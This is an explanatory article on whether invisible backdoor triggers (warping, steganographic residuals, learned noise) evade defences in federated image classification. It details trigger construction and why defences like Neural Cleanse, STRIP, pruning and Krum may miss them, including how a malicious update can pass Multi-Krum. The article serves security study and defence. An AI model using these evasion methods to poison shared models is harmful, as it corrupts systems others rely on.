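# Do invisible distortion triggers evade backdoor defences in federated learning?

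## Backdoors in federated learning and what a defender can see

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that never leaves its owners. Phones, hospitals or banks each train a copy of the model on their own records and send only the changes in the model to a central computer, which merges them. Google uses the method for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard and Apple uses it for speech recognition in Siri, according to *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021).

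Federated learning helps privacy, but it also means that nobody checks the participants' data, so a malicious participant can teach the shared model a hidden rule, known as a backdoor. The model then gives any image that carries a secret mark the label the attacker chose, while other images get their usual labels. In early designs the mark was a small visible patch. Later designs change the whole image so faintly that people rarely notice, by bending it slightly, hiding a message in it or adding learned noise. Whether these invisible distortion triggers also get past defences depends first on what the defender can inspect, which is much less than usual in federated learning.

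### One round of federated averaging

The name and the standard algorithm, federated averaging, both come from McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. The participants that hold data are the clients, and the party that combines their results is the server. In each round the server picks a random subset of clients and sends them the current model. Each of them trains it for a few passes over its own data and returns an update, meaning the difference between the parameters it ended with and the ones it received. The server averages the updates, with more weight for clients that hold more data, and adds the average to the model. Lachnit and Karame (2025), in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, give a formula for this step, which amounts to

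$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \sum_{k \in S} p_k\,u_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{n_k}{\sum_{j \in S} n_j}$$

where $\theta_{\text{old}}$ and $\theta_{\text{new}}$ stand for the model's parameters before and after the round, $S$ for the set of selected clients, $u_k$ for the update from client $k$, $n_k$ for the number of training examples that client holds, and $p_k$ for the weight this gives it.

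For example, a parameter is currently 0.50, and the three selected clients have 100, 300 and 600 images. Their updates for this parameter are +0.10, −0.02 and +0.04. The server weights each update by the client's share of the images (0.1, 0.3 and 0.6), so the average is 0.010 − 0.006 + 0.024 = 0.028, and the parameter moves to 0.528. The server does the same calculation for each of the millions of parameters in a real model.

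The weights depend on the number of images each client reports. If the first client claims 9,100 images instead of 100, its weight rises from 0.10 to 0.91 and the parameter moves to about 0.593, close to the 0.60 that client would have produced alone. For this reason, *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for backdoor attacks and defences, gives every update the same weight. Equal weights also dilute an attack, because one malicious update in a round of ten clients counts for a tenth of the result.

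### Backdoors and how researchers score them

*Backdoor attacks and defense mechanisms in federated learning* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2025) traces backdoors in image classifiers to BadNets, which Gu and colleagues introduced in 2018. In the survey's example, an attacker pastes a yellow square (the trigger) into the bottom-right corner of some photographs of traffic signs and relabels them "speed limit" (the target label). A model trained on the altered set classifies ordinary signs correctly but classifies any sign with the square as a speed limit.

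The attacker therefore wants two things from the same parameters. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, express this as a sum of two losses, which for a single target label $y^*$ comes to

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)\in D} L\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big) \;+\; \sum_{(x,y)\in D_p} L\big(f_\theta(\varphi(x)),\,y^*\big)$$

The first term rewards correct labels on the clean images in $D$. The second rewards the target label on the images in $D_p$ after the function $\varphi$ has applied the trigger. For a patch trigger, $\varphi$ overwrites a few pixels in a fixed spot, while for an invisible distortion trigger it slightly changes pixels all over the image. Only $\varphi$ differs between the two formulas. The choice of $\varphi$ matters for defences through its effect on the model the attacker ends up with and the update the compromised client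 sends.

Two numbers describe the outcome. Clean accuracy is the share of images without a trigger that the model labels correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that receive the target label. The details of the second vary. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, a review of backdoors that several clients plant together, count only images whose true label is not the target label already:

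$$\text{ASR} = \Pr\big[f_\theta(\varphi(x)) = y^* \;\big|\; y \neq y^*\big]$$

The formula in Lachnit and Karame does not exclude images that already belong to the target class. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten equally large classes, a perfectly accurate model with no backdoor would therefore score 10%, because a tenth of the triggered images belong to the target class. It would score zero if those images were excluded.

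Both numbers also vary from round to round, so a paper that reports only the last round may overstate how well the attack usually works. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) averages over the last tenth of training for this reason.

### Clients with different data

One person's photographs are not a fair sample of everyone's. Researchers call such client data non-IID (not "independent and identically distributed"), and McMahan and colleagues treated it as a defining feature of federated learning from the start.

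Most experiments create this unevenness artificially by splitting a public dataset among simulated clients. Experimenters usually draw each client's class shares from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random sets of shares that add up to one, and then hand out images to match. A parameter, α, sets how uneven the shares are. All clients have the same mix of classes when α is very large, and each client holds a single class as α approaches zero. *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (Hsu, Qi and Brown, 2019) used this method to split CIFAR-10 among 100 clients with 500 images each.

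Dao and colleagues use α = 0.5, and found values from 0.2 to 0.9 in earlier work. Comparing these values across papers takes some care because papers follow two conventions. Hsu and colleagues multiply α by each class's overall share, so with ten equal classes each class gets α/10. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) gives every class the full α. With ten equal classes and α = 0.5, two images drawn from the same client have the same label 70% of the time on average under the first convention and 25% under the second, compared with 10% if every client had the same mix of classes.

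Uneven data makes training harder even without an attacker. In one setting, where five of the 100 clients took part in each round, Hsu and colleagues saw the accuracy of plain federated averaging fall to around 35% on the most skewed splits, against 86% for central training. Uneven data also makes an attacker harder to spot. An honest client that holds mostly pictures of ships will send an unusual update, so a defence that looks for unusual updates will either penalise honest clients or accept updates it should reject. Li and colleagues list this among the main reasons why defences built for central training work poorly in federated learning.

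### The usual threat model

In nearly all of this research, the attacker controls only some of the clients, but has full control over their data, their training and the updates they send. *FedSurrogate* (2026), which proposes a defence, specifies that compromised clients may coordinate and may alter their updates after training, but cannot read or change honest clients' data or updates, and make up less than half of all clients. The server follows the protocol, though it may try to learn information from the updates.

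Researchers disagree about what share of clients an attacker could plausibly control. Dao and colleagues assume 10%. Chen and colleagues report that earlier attacks often needed 20% to 50% to remain effective, and argue for 1% to 10%. Shejwalkar and colleagues set a much lower practical ceiling for systems that run on consumer devices: 0.1% if the attacker can only tamper with data, and 0.01% if the attacker has to break into devices and manipulate the updates directly. They point out that a quarter of Gboard's roughly one billion installations would be 250 million phones. Their paper is about attacks that lower a model's general accuracy, not about backdoors, but taking over a phone is equally difficult for both kinds of attack.

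An attacker's strength depends on both the percentage of clients compromised and how often the server selects them, because a compromised client can act only in rounds for which it is selected. Suppose 10 of 100 clients are compromised and the server selects 10 at random each round. On average, one compromised client takes part, and in about a third of rounds none does. Many published experiments instead place a fixed number of compromised clients in every round. Chen and colleagues calculate that an attacker would need to control 71 of the 100 clients to be 99% sure of having at least four among the ten selected. A success rate obtained with guaranteed participation therefore reflects a much stronger attacker than the stated percentage suggests.

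Real systems, however, may have little protection. Only three of the 14 federated learning platforms that Chen and colleagues list come with a robust aggregation rule, which combines updates in a way that limits the influence of unusual ones.

### What a defender can inspect

A defender might look for a backdoor in the training samples, the finished model or the updates that clients send. In central training, one organisation holds the samples and the model, and there are no client updates. In federated learning, the clients keep their samples and send updates to a server, which combines them into a shared model.

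The training samples stay on the clients, and so do their activations, the values that neurons in the network take when a sample passes through it. This is a problem for defences such as activation clustering, which looks for a separate group among the activations of samples that share a label. Poisoned samples can form such a group only if the defender has them, and the server normally receives no training images. Asking the clients to run the check does not help much, because only compromised clients hold poisoned samples and they have no reason to report them.

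The model is easier to access, because the server and the clients it selects have a fresh copy after every round. But many ways of examining a model involve running images through it. Pruning, for example, removes neurons that clean inputs hardly activate, so the defender needs clean inputs to identify them. Li and colleagues therefore distinguish a "regular" defender, who knows only what passes through the server, from a "powerful" one with extra resources such as an additional dataset. Dao and colleagues allow the server no clean data, and argue that defences which assume it contradict the privacy guarantees that motivate federated learning. Even if a server has some clean images, they do not contain the trigger, so running them through the model shows only how it responds to ordinary inputs.

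Clients can supply some of what the server lacks. Lian and colleagues describe CrowdGuard, a defence in which clients examine the behaviour of hidden neurons and send feedback, with the help of trusted hardware. This check again relies on the participants' images, and an honest participant's images carry no trigger.

That leaves the updates, which the server always receives. In the defence model of *MARS* (2025), the server can see only the parameters of the clients' local models in each round. Robust aggregation works on these parameters. An image trigger appears in them only as some difference in a very long list of numbers, and there is no obvious reason why a distortion that is faint to the eye should leave a faint trace in that list.

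Sometimes the server cannot see individual updates either, because a cryptographic technique called secure aggregation reveals only their combined result. Lian and colleagues note that this removes the signal most server-side filters depend on. Chen and colleagues found that more than half of the industrial platforms they surveyed do not offer secure aggregation, so it is reasonable to assume that the server sees each update in many systems, though not in the most private ones.

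### Three meanings of "evade"

Papers on backdoors say that an attack is stealthy, imperceptible or able to evade detection, and they do not always mean the same thing.

A trigger can be invisible in the sense that people don't notice it, as with a slight warp but not a yellow square. In central training, this helps the attacker because someone who looks through the dataset might spot the squares. In federated learning, nobody but the attacker looks through a compromised client's images, so invisibility helps mostly later, when somebody submits a triggered image to the finished model and a person may be watching. The term "attack imperceptibility" can mislead, because Li and colleagues use it for the similarity between poisoned and honest *updates*, not for how an image looks.

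A defence can also miss an attack by failing to flag the poisoned sample, model or update. For updates, Dao and colleagues measure this with recall, the share of malicious updates that a defence catches, and precision, the share of flagged updates that are malicious. Nguyen and colleagues give the formula for precision but call it the "true positive rate". Some papers use a weaker standard, such as *FAROS* (2026), which defines stealthiness as performance on clean inputs that is indistinguishable from an honest model's. An attack that meets this standard passes an accuracy check but may still be caught by a defence that looks at anything else.

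Finally, a backdoor can remain effective after a defence has acted, which is measured as a high attack success rate in the defended model. This is separate from whether the attack is detected. Norm clipping shortens any update that exceeds a set length and flags no client as malicious. In the benchmark by Dao and colleagues, it still cut the attack success rate from 99.4% to zero against a patch trigger on CIFAR-10, delivered in a single round through enlarged updates. The same benchmark includes a version of Multi-Krum, which keeps the updates that lie closest to one another, that is given the number of malicious updates in each round. It caught about 82% of the malicious updates from an attack with a learned perturbation trigger, but the attack success rate was still 100%.

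## How warping, steganographic and learned triggers change an image

A patch trigger makes the same change to every image. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026), which uses backdoored models as test material, puts a white square of 3 × 3 pixels in the corner of CIFAR-10 photographs, covering 9 of the 1,024 pixel positions. In a common variant, the attacker blends the square into the photograph with a weight of 0.2, so a pixel with a brightness of 100 (on a scale from 0 to 255) becomes 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 255 = 131. The square is fainter, but its pattern and position are still the same in every image. With most invisible distortion triggers, by contrast, the pixel changes depend on the image.

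### Warping

Nguyen and Tran (2021) argued in *WaNet* that earlier triggers were easy to spot because they added something foreign to the image, such as a square, stripes or a fake reflection. The WaNet trigger only moves what is already there. Nguyen and Tran ruled out simple rotations and changes of perspective, because an ordinary photograph taken from another angle would contain the same distortion. They chose an elastic warp, which bends the image smoothly and by different amounts in different places.

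The attacker creates one warp and applies it to every image. It starts as a coarse grid of k × k control points, each with a random horizontal and a random vertical offset between −1 and 1. Dividing these offsets by their average size and multiplying them by a strength s ensures that the average size is always s. Bicubic interpolation, a standard way of drawing a smooth surface through scattered values, then enlarges the grid until every pixel has its own offset. Finally, a clipping step keeps the offsets from pointing outside the image. In one line, with $R$ for the random offsets,

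$$M = \text{clip}\!\left(\text{enlarge}\!\left(s \cdot \frac{R}{\text{mean}\,|R|}\right)\right)$$

Nguyen and Tran used k = 4 and s = 0.5. The whole trigger is therefore defined by 32 random numbers, two for each of 16 control points, which expand into 2,048 offsets on a 32 × 32 image. The paper's description implies that offsets are in pixels, so the average shift at a control point would be half a pixel in each direction. The warp was almost invisible with k below 6 and s below 0.75. But if either value was too small, the network treated the few warped images as ordinary images with wrong labels and did not learn the backdoor well.

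The offsets show where in the *original* image each pixel of the new image gets its brightness. Take the pixel in column 10, row 20, with an original brightness of 110 and an offset of 0.4 to the right and 0.2 up. Its new brightness comes from the point at column 10.4, row 19.8, which lies between four pixels. Bilinear sampling averages the four and gives nearer pixels more weight:

| Pixel | Brightness | Weight | Contribution |
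|---|---|---|---|
| column 10, row 19 | 100 | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 12.0 |
| column 11, row 19 | 120 | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 | 9.6 |
| column 10, row 20 | 110 | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | 52.8 |
| column 11, row 20 | 140 | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 | 44.8 |

The warp raises the pixel's brightness from 110 to 119.2. If all four pixels had been 110, the brightness would not have changed. If column 10 had been black and column 11 white, it would have gone from 0 to 102. A warp therefore leaves flat areas unchanged but can greatly change pixels along sharp edges, so the same warp produces different pixel changes in different images.

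Training on these images produced models with high clean accuracy and a high attack success rate, but the models had learned the small pixel-level traces that resampling leaves behind rather than the warp itself. Nguyen and Tran discovered this with Neural Cleanse, a defence that searches, for each label, for the smallest patch that makes a model assign that label to any image. For the label "airplane", the search produced a large shape resembling an airplane on a clean CIFAR-10 model, but only a few scattered dots on the backdoored model, which were small enough to reveal the backdoor.

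They therefore added a "noise mode" to the training. In their experiments, 10% of the training images had the attacker's warp and the target label, while another 20% had a different, randomly disturbed warp and kept their correct labels. Traces common to all resampled images now appeared more often with correct labels than with the target label, so the network had to learn the attacker's particular warp instead. According to the paper's formula, the disturbed warp is the attacker's warp plus a separate random offset at every pixel, so the network learned to tell a smooth warp from jagged versions of it. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 99.55% with the attacker's warp. The model correctly labelled 93.55% of images with a disturbed warp, compared with 94.15% of unaltered images.

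The same two researchers had used a similar idea in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020), where a generator network draws a different pattern for each image. The training set included correctly labelled images carrying patterns made for other images, so that each pattern would work only on its own image.

### Hidden messages

Steganography hides a message inside something that looks ordinary. Li, Xue and colleagues (2019), in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization*, used a simple version that needs no neural network to produce the trigger. Computers usually store each colour value as eight bits, and flipping the last bit changes the value by only one, for example from 142 to 143. The researchers replaced these last bits with the bits of a text, typically the word "Apple" repeated 100 times. That text takes up 4,000 bits, but a CIFAR-10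 photograph has only 3,072 colour values, so the remaining 928 bits replace second-to-last bits, and no value changes by more than three.

The model needed 300 passes over the training data to learn the backdoor with 200 characters of text and only 11 with 600 characters, but the longer text altered more of the image. The trigger is still a fixed pattern of bits in fixed positions, like a patch too faint to see.

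Later steganographic triggers use a pair of neural networks, following a design with a harmless purpose. Tancik, Mildenhall and Ng (2019), in *StegaStamp*, wanted to hide web links in printed photographs. Their encoder takes an image and a message of 100 bits and produces a residual, a faint layer of changes to add to the image. Their decoder takes the altered image and tries to recover the message. The two networks train together on a combined loss:

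$$L = a\,L_{\text{size}} + b\,L_{\text{similarity}} + c\,L_{\text{critic}} + d\,L_{\text{message}}$$

The first three terms keep the altered image close to the original. $L_{\text{size}}$ penalises a large residual, $L_{\text{similarity}}$ penalises differences measured by a network trained to imitate human judgements of similarity, and $L_{\text{critic}}$ comes from a critic network trained to tell altered images from originals. The last term, $L_{\text{message}}$, penalises errors in the recovered message. The weights a, b, c and d set how much each term counts. Training worked better when the first three weights started at zero, so that the networks learned to encode and recover the message before they were penalised for changing the image.

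Longer messages are harder to hide, as with the repeated "Apple". Tancik and colleagues found that structural similarity, a score that equals 1 for identical images, fell from 0.905 with 100-bit messages to 0.793 with 200-bit messages. They also acknowledged that the residual is sometimes visible in large smooth areas, such as a clear sky.

*Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) turned this design into a backdoor. The attacker uses the encoder to hide a short string, such as the name of the target label, in 10% of the training images and gives those images the target label. The encoder's training loss weights the three image-quality terms at 2.0, 1.5 and 0.5 and the message term at 1.5. The decoder is not used once the encoder is trained. The classifier never reads the string but learns to associate the encoder's changes with the target label.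 The attacker needs to alter only the training data, not the training procedure.

The residual differs from image to image even when the string stays the same, because the encoder fits its changes to the content. Li, Li and colleagues tested images with a residual made for a different image. On photographs of objects from ImageNet, a large image collection, the attack success rate fell from 99.5% to 23.3%. On photographs of celebrities' faces it fell only from 100% to 98.1%, which the researchers suggest may be because faces resemble one another. How specific these triggers are to one image therefore depends on the data. An encoder trained on faces worked almost as well on objects (99.4%), and nearly all images of random noise received the target label once the encoder had altered them.

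Such a residual is less faint than the word "invisible" suggests. On the ImageNet photographs, the largest change to any single colour value averaged 83 out of 255. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of how close two images are, was 27.2 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of about 11 out of 255. A patch scored 25.6 and a blended patch 45.8, where higher means closer to the original. Li, Li and colleagues themselves call the blended patch "still quite obvious", especially on a dark background, despite its much higher score. The measure averages over the whole image, so a faint change confined to a small square hardly affects it, but people can still notice the square.

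Fine changes can also be fragile. *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (2026) notes that formats such as JPEG save space by discarding fine detail, which can severely weaken an invisible trigger. Tancik and colleagues simulated blur, colour shifts and compression during training so that their networks could withstand such damage. Without these simulations, the decoder failed at any level of JPEG compression. A warp may be sturdier because it bends whole shapes. When Nguyen and Tran photographed 50 warped images on a screen with a phone, the attack succeeded on 96% of them.

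### Learned perturbations

Warping and steganographic triggers are ready before the backdoored model starts training. Doan, Lao and colleagues (2021), in *LIRA*, trained the trigger and the model together. A generator network $G$ looks at an image and produces faint noise for it, and the triggered image is

$$\varphi(x) = x + G(x), \qquad \lVert G(x) \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The condition on the right is a maximum-norm bound, so no single colour value may change by more than ε. Doan and colleagues set ε to 0.005. If colour values run from 0 to 1, that is just over one step on the scale from 0 to 255, whereas the steganographic residual peaks at 83 on average.

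The classifier learns to label clean images correctly and triggered images as the target, with equal weight on both, while the generator learns to produce noise that makes the current classifier output the target label. Updating both at every step can make training unstable, so Doan and colleagues replaced the generator with its updated version only after each full pass over the data. After 50 passes they froze the generator and continued to train the classifier alone, because otherwise the classifier's accuracy on clean images stayed too low on all but the easiest dataset.

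The noise can be extremely faint because the generator and the classifier adapt to each other. *Supplementary Materials for LIRA* (Doan, Lao and colleagues, 2021) reports tests in which the backdoor still worked almost perfectly with the noise bounded at 0.002. It suggests a bound below 0.01 for small images, but in larger images the researchers could see no difference even at 0.1.

*FTA* (2023), which brings this type of trigger to federated learning, replaces the maximum norm with the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of all squared changes. If the generator's noise exceeds the bound, the method shrinks all of it by the same factor:

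$$G(x) \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{G(x)}{\max\!\big(1,\; \lVert G(x)\rVert_2/\varepsilon\big)}$$

With ε = 2, for example, noise with a norm of 3 shrinks by a third and noise with a norm of 1 stays as it is.

Euclidean and maximum-norm bounds permit different kinds of noise. Changing all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.005 gives a Euclidean norm of about 0.28. A Euclidean bound of 0.28 would also let the generator concentrate the change in a 3 × 3 square, shifting each value by about 14 steps out of 255, or in a single value, shifting it by about 71. A maximum-norm bound of 0.005 would prevent this by limiting the change to each value. A fixed Euclidean bound also becomes stricter per pixel as images grow, because more pixels share the same total. Interpreting ε therefore requires knowing the type of norm, the size of the image and the scale of its colour values.

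An attacker can prepare a warp, or an encoder that hides messages in images, without seeing the model, but a LIRA generator learns perturbations that change a particular classifier's predictions. In federated learning the shared model changes after every round, so the attacker may have to keep retraining the generator.

### Whether people notice

Nguyen and Tran tested visibility on 25 photographs of German traffic signs. For each method they mixed the 25 originals with 25 triggered versions and asked 40 people to say which images were genuine, after explaining how the attack worked. Doan and colleagues later ran a similar test for LIRA. Both papers report the share of wrong answers:

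| Trigger | Wrong on triggered images | Wrong on clean images | Wrong overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 8.7% | 6.1% | 7.4% |
| Blended patch | 1.4% | 10.1% | 5.7% |
| Fake reflection | 2.3% | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 38.6% | 17.4% | 28.0% |
| Learned noise (LIRA) | 60.8% | 40.0% | 50.4% |

Guessing would give 50% in the last column. The warp fooled people about four times as often as earlier triggers, but Nguyen and Tran overstate this when they conclude that their images are "undetectable by humans". Participants identified 61% of the warped images and were right 72% of the time overall. Some of the images were recognisable by slightly bent edges and circles that were not quite round. A warp is probably harder to hide in traffic signs because people know what shape they should be, and the same distortion might pass unnoticed in a photograph of a dog.

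Participants called 60.8% of LIRA's triggered images genuine and 60.0% of the clean ones, so they did no better than chance at telling them apart. The comparison with WaNet's warp is less reliable. LIRA's paper gives exactly the same figures for the other methods as the WaNet paper, which suggests that Doan and colleagues copied them and that different people judged the two triggers.

*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) later used a stricter test for a different invisible trigger. It asked 20 briefed participants to pick the one poisoned image out of five, and they did no better than chance. Because participants had to pick one image, a general tendency to call images genuine could not distort the result. The two steganography papers on backdoors rely on similarity scores and sample pictures instead, so the evidence that people overlook their triggers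 is weaker.

### The triggers compared

| Trigger | Example | Fixed or per image | Geometric or additive | Depends on the current model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | BadNets | Fixed | Neither: overwrites pixels | No |
| Warp | Nguyen and Tran | Fixed warp, but pixel changes vary with the image | Geometric | No |
| Text in the last bits | Li, Xue and colleagues | Fixed text in fixed positions | Additive, in very small steps | No |
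| Steganographic residual | Li, Li and colleagues | Per image | Additive | No: the encoder trains separately |
| Learned noise, maximum norm | Doan and colleagues | Per image | Additive, with a limit on each value | Yes, until the generator is frozen |
| Learned noise, Euclidean norm | *FTA* | Per image | Additive, with a limit on the total | Yes |

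## What the design of each defence predicts

Each defence assumes that a backdoor leaves a particular kind of trace, such as a separate group of activations, a set of idle neurons or an unusual update. Most of the standard defences were designed when triggers were patches or other fixed patterns. Some of their assumptions fail when the trigger is a warp, a hidden message or learned noise, but others don't depend on what the trigger looks like.

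### Activation clustering

A backdoored model gives the target label to two kinds of images for different reasons. It recognises a real speed-limit sign by its usual features, and a stop sign with a sticker by the sticker. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, turned this difference into a defence for organisations that train on data they do not trust:

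1. Train the model on all the data.
2. Run every training sample through the model and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Group these records by label.
4. Within each label, compress the activations to a few dimensions and split them into two clusters with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearer of two centres.
5. Decide whether one of the clusters is poisoned.

K-means always produces two clusters, even for a clean label, so the last step is to decide whether one of them is poisoned. One test compares their sizes. Clean labels split roughly in half, while more than 99% of poisoned samples landed in a different cluster from the genuine ones. If a tenth of a label's samples are poisoned, one cluster should therefore hold about a tenth of that label's samples. Another test uses the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data, and treats scores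 above a threshold of 0.10 to 0.15 as suspicious. The test that needs the most computation retrains the model without the suspect cluster, then uses the retrained model to classify that cluster's samples. The cluster counts as poisoned if more of its samples receive some other label than their own.

None of these steps examines pixels, so a warp that no person notices could still produce a distinctive group of activations, which the defence would find as easily as a sticker's. A trigger should escape only if it gives images activations like those of genuine target images, which some learned perturbations are designed to do. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) supports this, since activation clustering could not detect triggers that exploit features an ordinary model already has. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible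 Defences* (2021) also warns that subtle triggers leave the two groups poorly separated, but its example is a single changed pixel, a very small patch. A federated server cannot use this defence against any trigger because it lacks the samples.

### Pruning and fine-tuning

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) is based on the observation that triggers activate neurons that stay idle on clean images. The defender runs clean images through the model, records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, and removes neurons one by one, least active first. The defender stops when accuracy on clean images has fallen by a set amount, such as 4%.

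The first neurons removed are usually idle for all images, so removing them changes nothing. The next ones respond only to the trigger, and removing them disables the backdoor. In the three models that Liu and colleagues tested, the backdoor stopped working after they had removed between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons. A defender who does not know the trigger cannot tell when this has happened, and so has to keep removing neurons until accuracy on clean images falls.

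Pruning fails if the backdoor relies on neurons that clean images also need. Liu and colleagues showed this with an attack that forced the backdoor and clean images to share neurons. In response, they added fine-tuning, a short period of further training on clean images. Fine-tuning has little effect on neurons that are idle on clean images, which pruning can remove, but it does change the shared neurons that pruning has to keep.

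Pruning removes neurons that are idle on clean images, and a sticker trigger is likely to need such neurons. A warp bends edges, which the network already has neurons to detect, and a learned perturbation may strengthen features that the network already associates with the target label. Pruning should therefore be less effective against warps and learned perturbations than against stickers, while fine-tuning may still help. The prediction is weaker for steganographic triggers, because their residual resembles nothing in ordinary photographs and may well use idle neurons.

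Federated versions of pruning do not need clean images on the server. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (Fang and Chen, 2023) describes one in which each client ranks the filters of the last convolutional layer by their activation on its own images, and the server averages the rankings to decide which filters to remove. Compromised clients also submit rankings, but the assumption about idle neurons is the same.

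### Neural Cleanse

Neural Cleanse works backwards from the finished model. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, reasoned that a backdoor creates a shortcut, so that a much smaller change turns any image into the target label than into any other label. For each label $t$ the defence searches for a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$ that minimise

$$L\big(f_\theta(x'),\,t\big) + \lambda \sum_{i,j} m_{i,j}, \qquad x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta$$

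The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, where 1 replaces the pixel with the pattern and 0 leaves it unchanged. During the search, the defence adjusts the weight λ so that more than 99% of clean images still receive label $t$ when the trigger is applied. The sum of the mask values measures the size of the smallest trigger the defence found for that label.

The defence flags a label whose sum is unusually small. Suppose the sums for ten labels are 16, 80, 90, 95, 100, 100, 105, 110, 115 and 120. Their median is 100, and the median distance from it is 10. The defence divides each label's distance from the median by 1.4826 × 10 and flags labels with small sums that score above 2. It therefore flags the label with a sum of 16, which scores 5.7, but not the label with a sum of 80, which scores 1.3.

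The search assumes that one mask and one pattern work on every image, which is true of a patch but not of a warp or an encoder's residual. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues make the same criticism of all defences of this type, which they say fail on triggers such as a change of image style.

Making the trigger faint would not by itself help the attacker, because the mask can take fractional values. A fixed change of 0.005 (on a scale from 0 to 1) to every pixel of a mid-grey CIFAR-10 image requires mask values of about 0.01, which add up to about 10 over the image's 1,024 pixels. That is less than the total of 16 for an opaque 4 × 4 patch.

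The search also doesn't have to find the attacker's own trigger, because any small pattern that works will expose the label. In two face-recognition models with original triggers of about 3,500 pixels, Wang, Yao and colleagues found working patterns with sums of 311 and 574. Nguyen and Tran's first warped models had the same weakness. An image-dependent trigger should therefore escape the search only if the model hasn't also learned a simpler shortcut.

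### STRIP and Grad-CAM

STRIP checks an image when somebody submits it to the finished model. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, blended each incoming image with clean ones, typically 100 of them in turn, and looked at how certain the model was about each blend. A ship blended with a dog should confuse it, but if a patch in the corner determines the label, the model will confidently predict the target label every time. The defence measures this with entropy, a measure of uncertainty, averaged over the $N$ blends:

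$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i} y_{n,i}\,\log_2 y_{n,i}$$

Here $y_{n,i}$ is the probability that the model gives label $i$ for blend $n$. With ten labels, equal probabilities give an entropy of 3.32 bits. If one label has a probability of 99% and the others share the rest evenly, the entropy is 0.11 bits. The defender sets a threshold that wrongly rejects a small share of clean images. In one CIFAR-10 test, a threshold of 0.28 bits rejected 1% of clean images.

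Faintness alone also doesn't evade STRIP, which missed only 0.1% of images with a patch that was 90% transparent. But it assumes that the trigger works on any image and survives blending. Blending a warped image with an ordinary one mixes bent and straight edges, and a residual made for one image no longer fits the content of the mixture. An equal blend also halves any learned noise. The model's predictions should then vary much as they do for clean images, and STRIP should miss the trigger. Unlike activation clustering, STRIP is easy to use in federated learning, since any client with the model and a few clean images can run it.

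*Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a way to visualise which parts of an image influenced a prediction. It weights each feature map in the final convolutional layer by how strongly it affects a chosen label, then adds the maps into a coarse heat map. Although Grad-CAM is not itself a defence, a bright spot on an irrelevant corner can reveal a patch. *SentiNet* (2018) uses such influential regions to detect triggers, but it is explicitly limited to triggers that are small, confined to one area and effective on any image. A distortion of the whole image should leave no such bright spot, even if several other defences would catch it, so a normal heat map is weak evidence of stealth.

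### Krum on six updates

The remaining defences work on client updates. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that a single malicious client can force a plain average to take any value. Choosing the update closest to all the others also fails, because several malicious clients can shift the centre with extreme updates while another sends an update at the shifted centre.

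Krum ignores updates that are far from the others. For $n$ updates, of which at most $f$ are malicious, it scores each one by adding up the squared distances to its $n - f - 2$ nearest neighbours. The server then uses only the update with the lowest score. The rule requires $n$ to be greater than $2f + 2$.

Suppose six clients, one of them malicious, train a model with one parameter. The honest updates are 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and each update's score is the sum of its squared distances to the three nearest other updates. A malicious update of 3.0 is nearest to 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, so its score is 3.24 + 3.61 + 4.00 = 10.85. If the malicious client sends 1.05 instead, the score is 0.0025 + 0.0025 + 0.0225 = 0.0275.

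| Update | Score if the malicious update is 3.0 | Score if it is 1.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.14 | 0.1125 |
| 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.0425 |
| 1.0 | 0.06 | 0.0225 |
| 1.1 | 0.06 | 0.0225 |
| 1.2 | 0.14 | 0.0725 |
| Malicious | 10.85 | 0.0275 |

Krum clearly rejects 3.0. It also rejects 1.05, but only narrowly, since the winning score is 0.0225 and three honest updates score worse than the malicious one. Multi-Krum, which averages several of the best-scoring updates, would include the 1.05 update. If it keeps five of the six updates, it drops the honest 0.8 and returns 1.05. With a malicious update of 3.0, it returns exactly the honest average of 1.0, so the inconspicuous update has more influence than the extreme one.

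Krum's guarantee assumes that honest updates are independent draws from the same distribution and do not vary too much. Under Blanchard and colleagues' formula, with ten updates and one malicious client, the overall standard deviation of honest updates must stay below about 21% of the length of the true gradient. Fang and Chen point out that federated clients usually violate the assumption of identical distributions. Even when that assumption holds, the guarantee concerns progress on the training task as a whole, which a backdoor is meant to leave intact.

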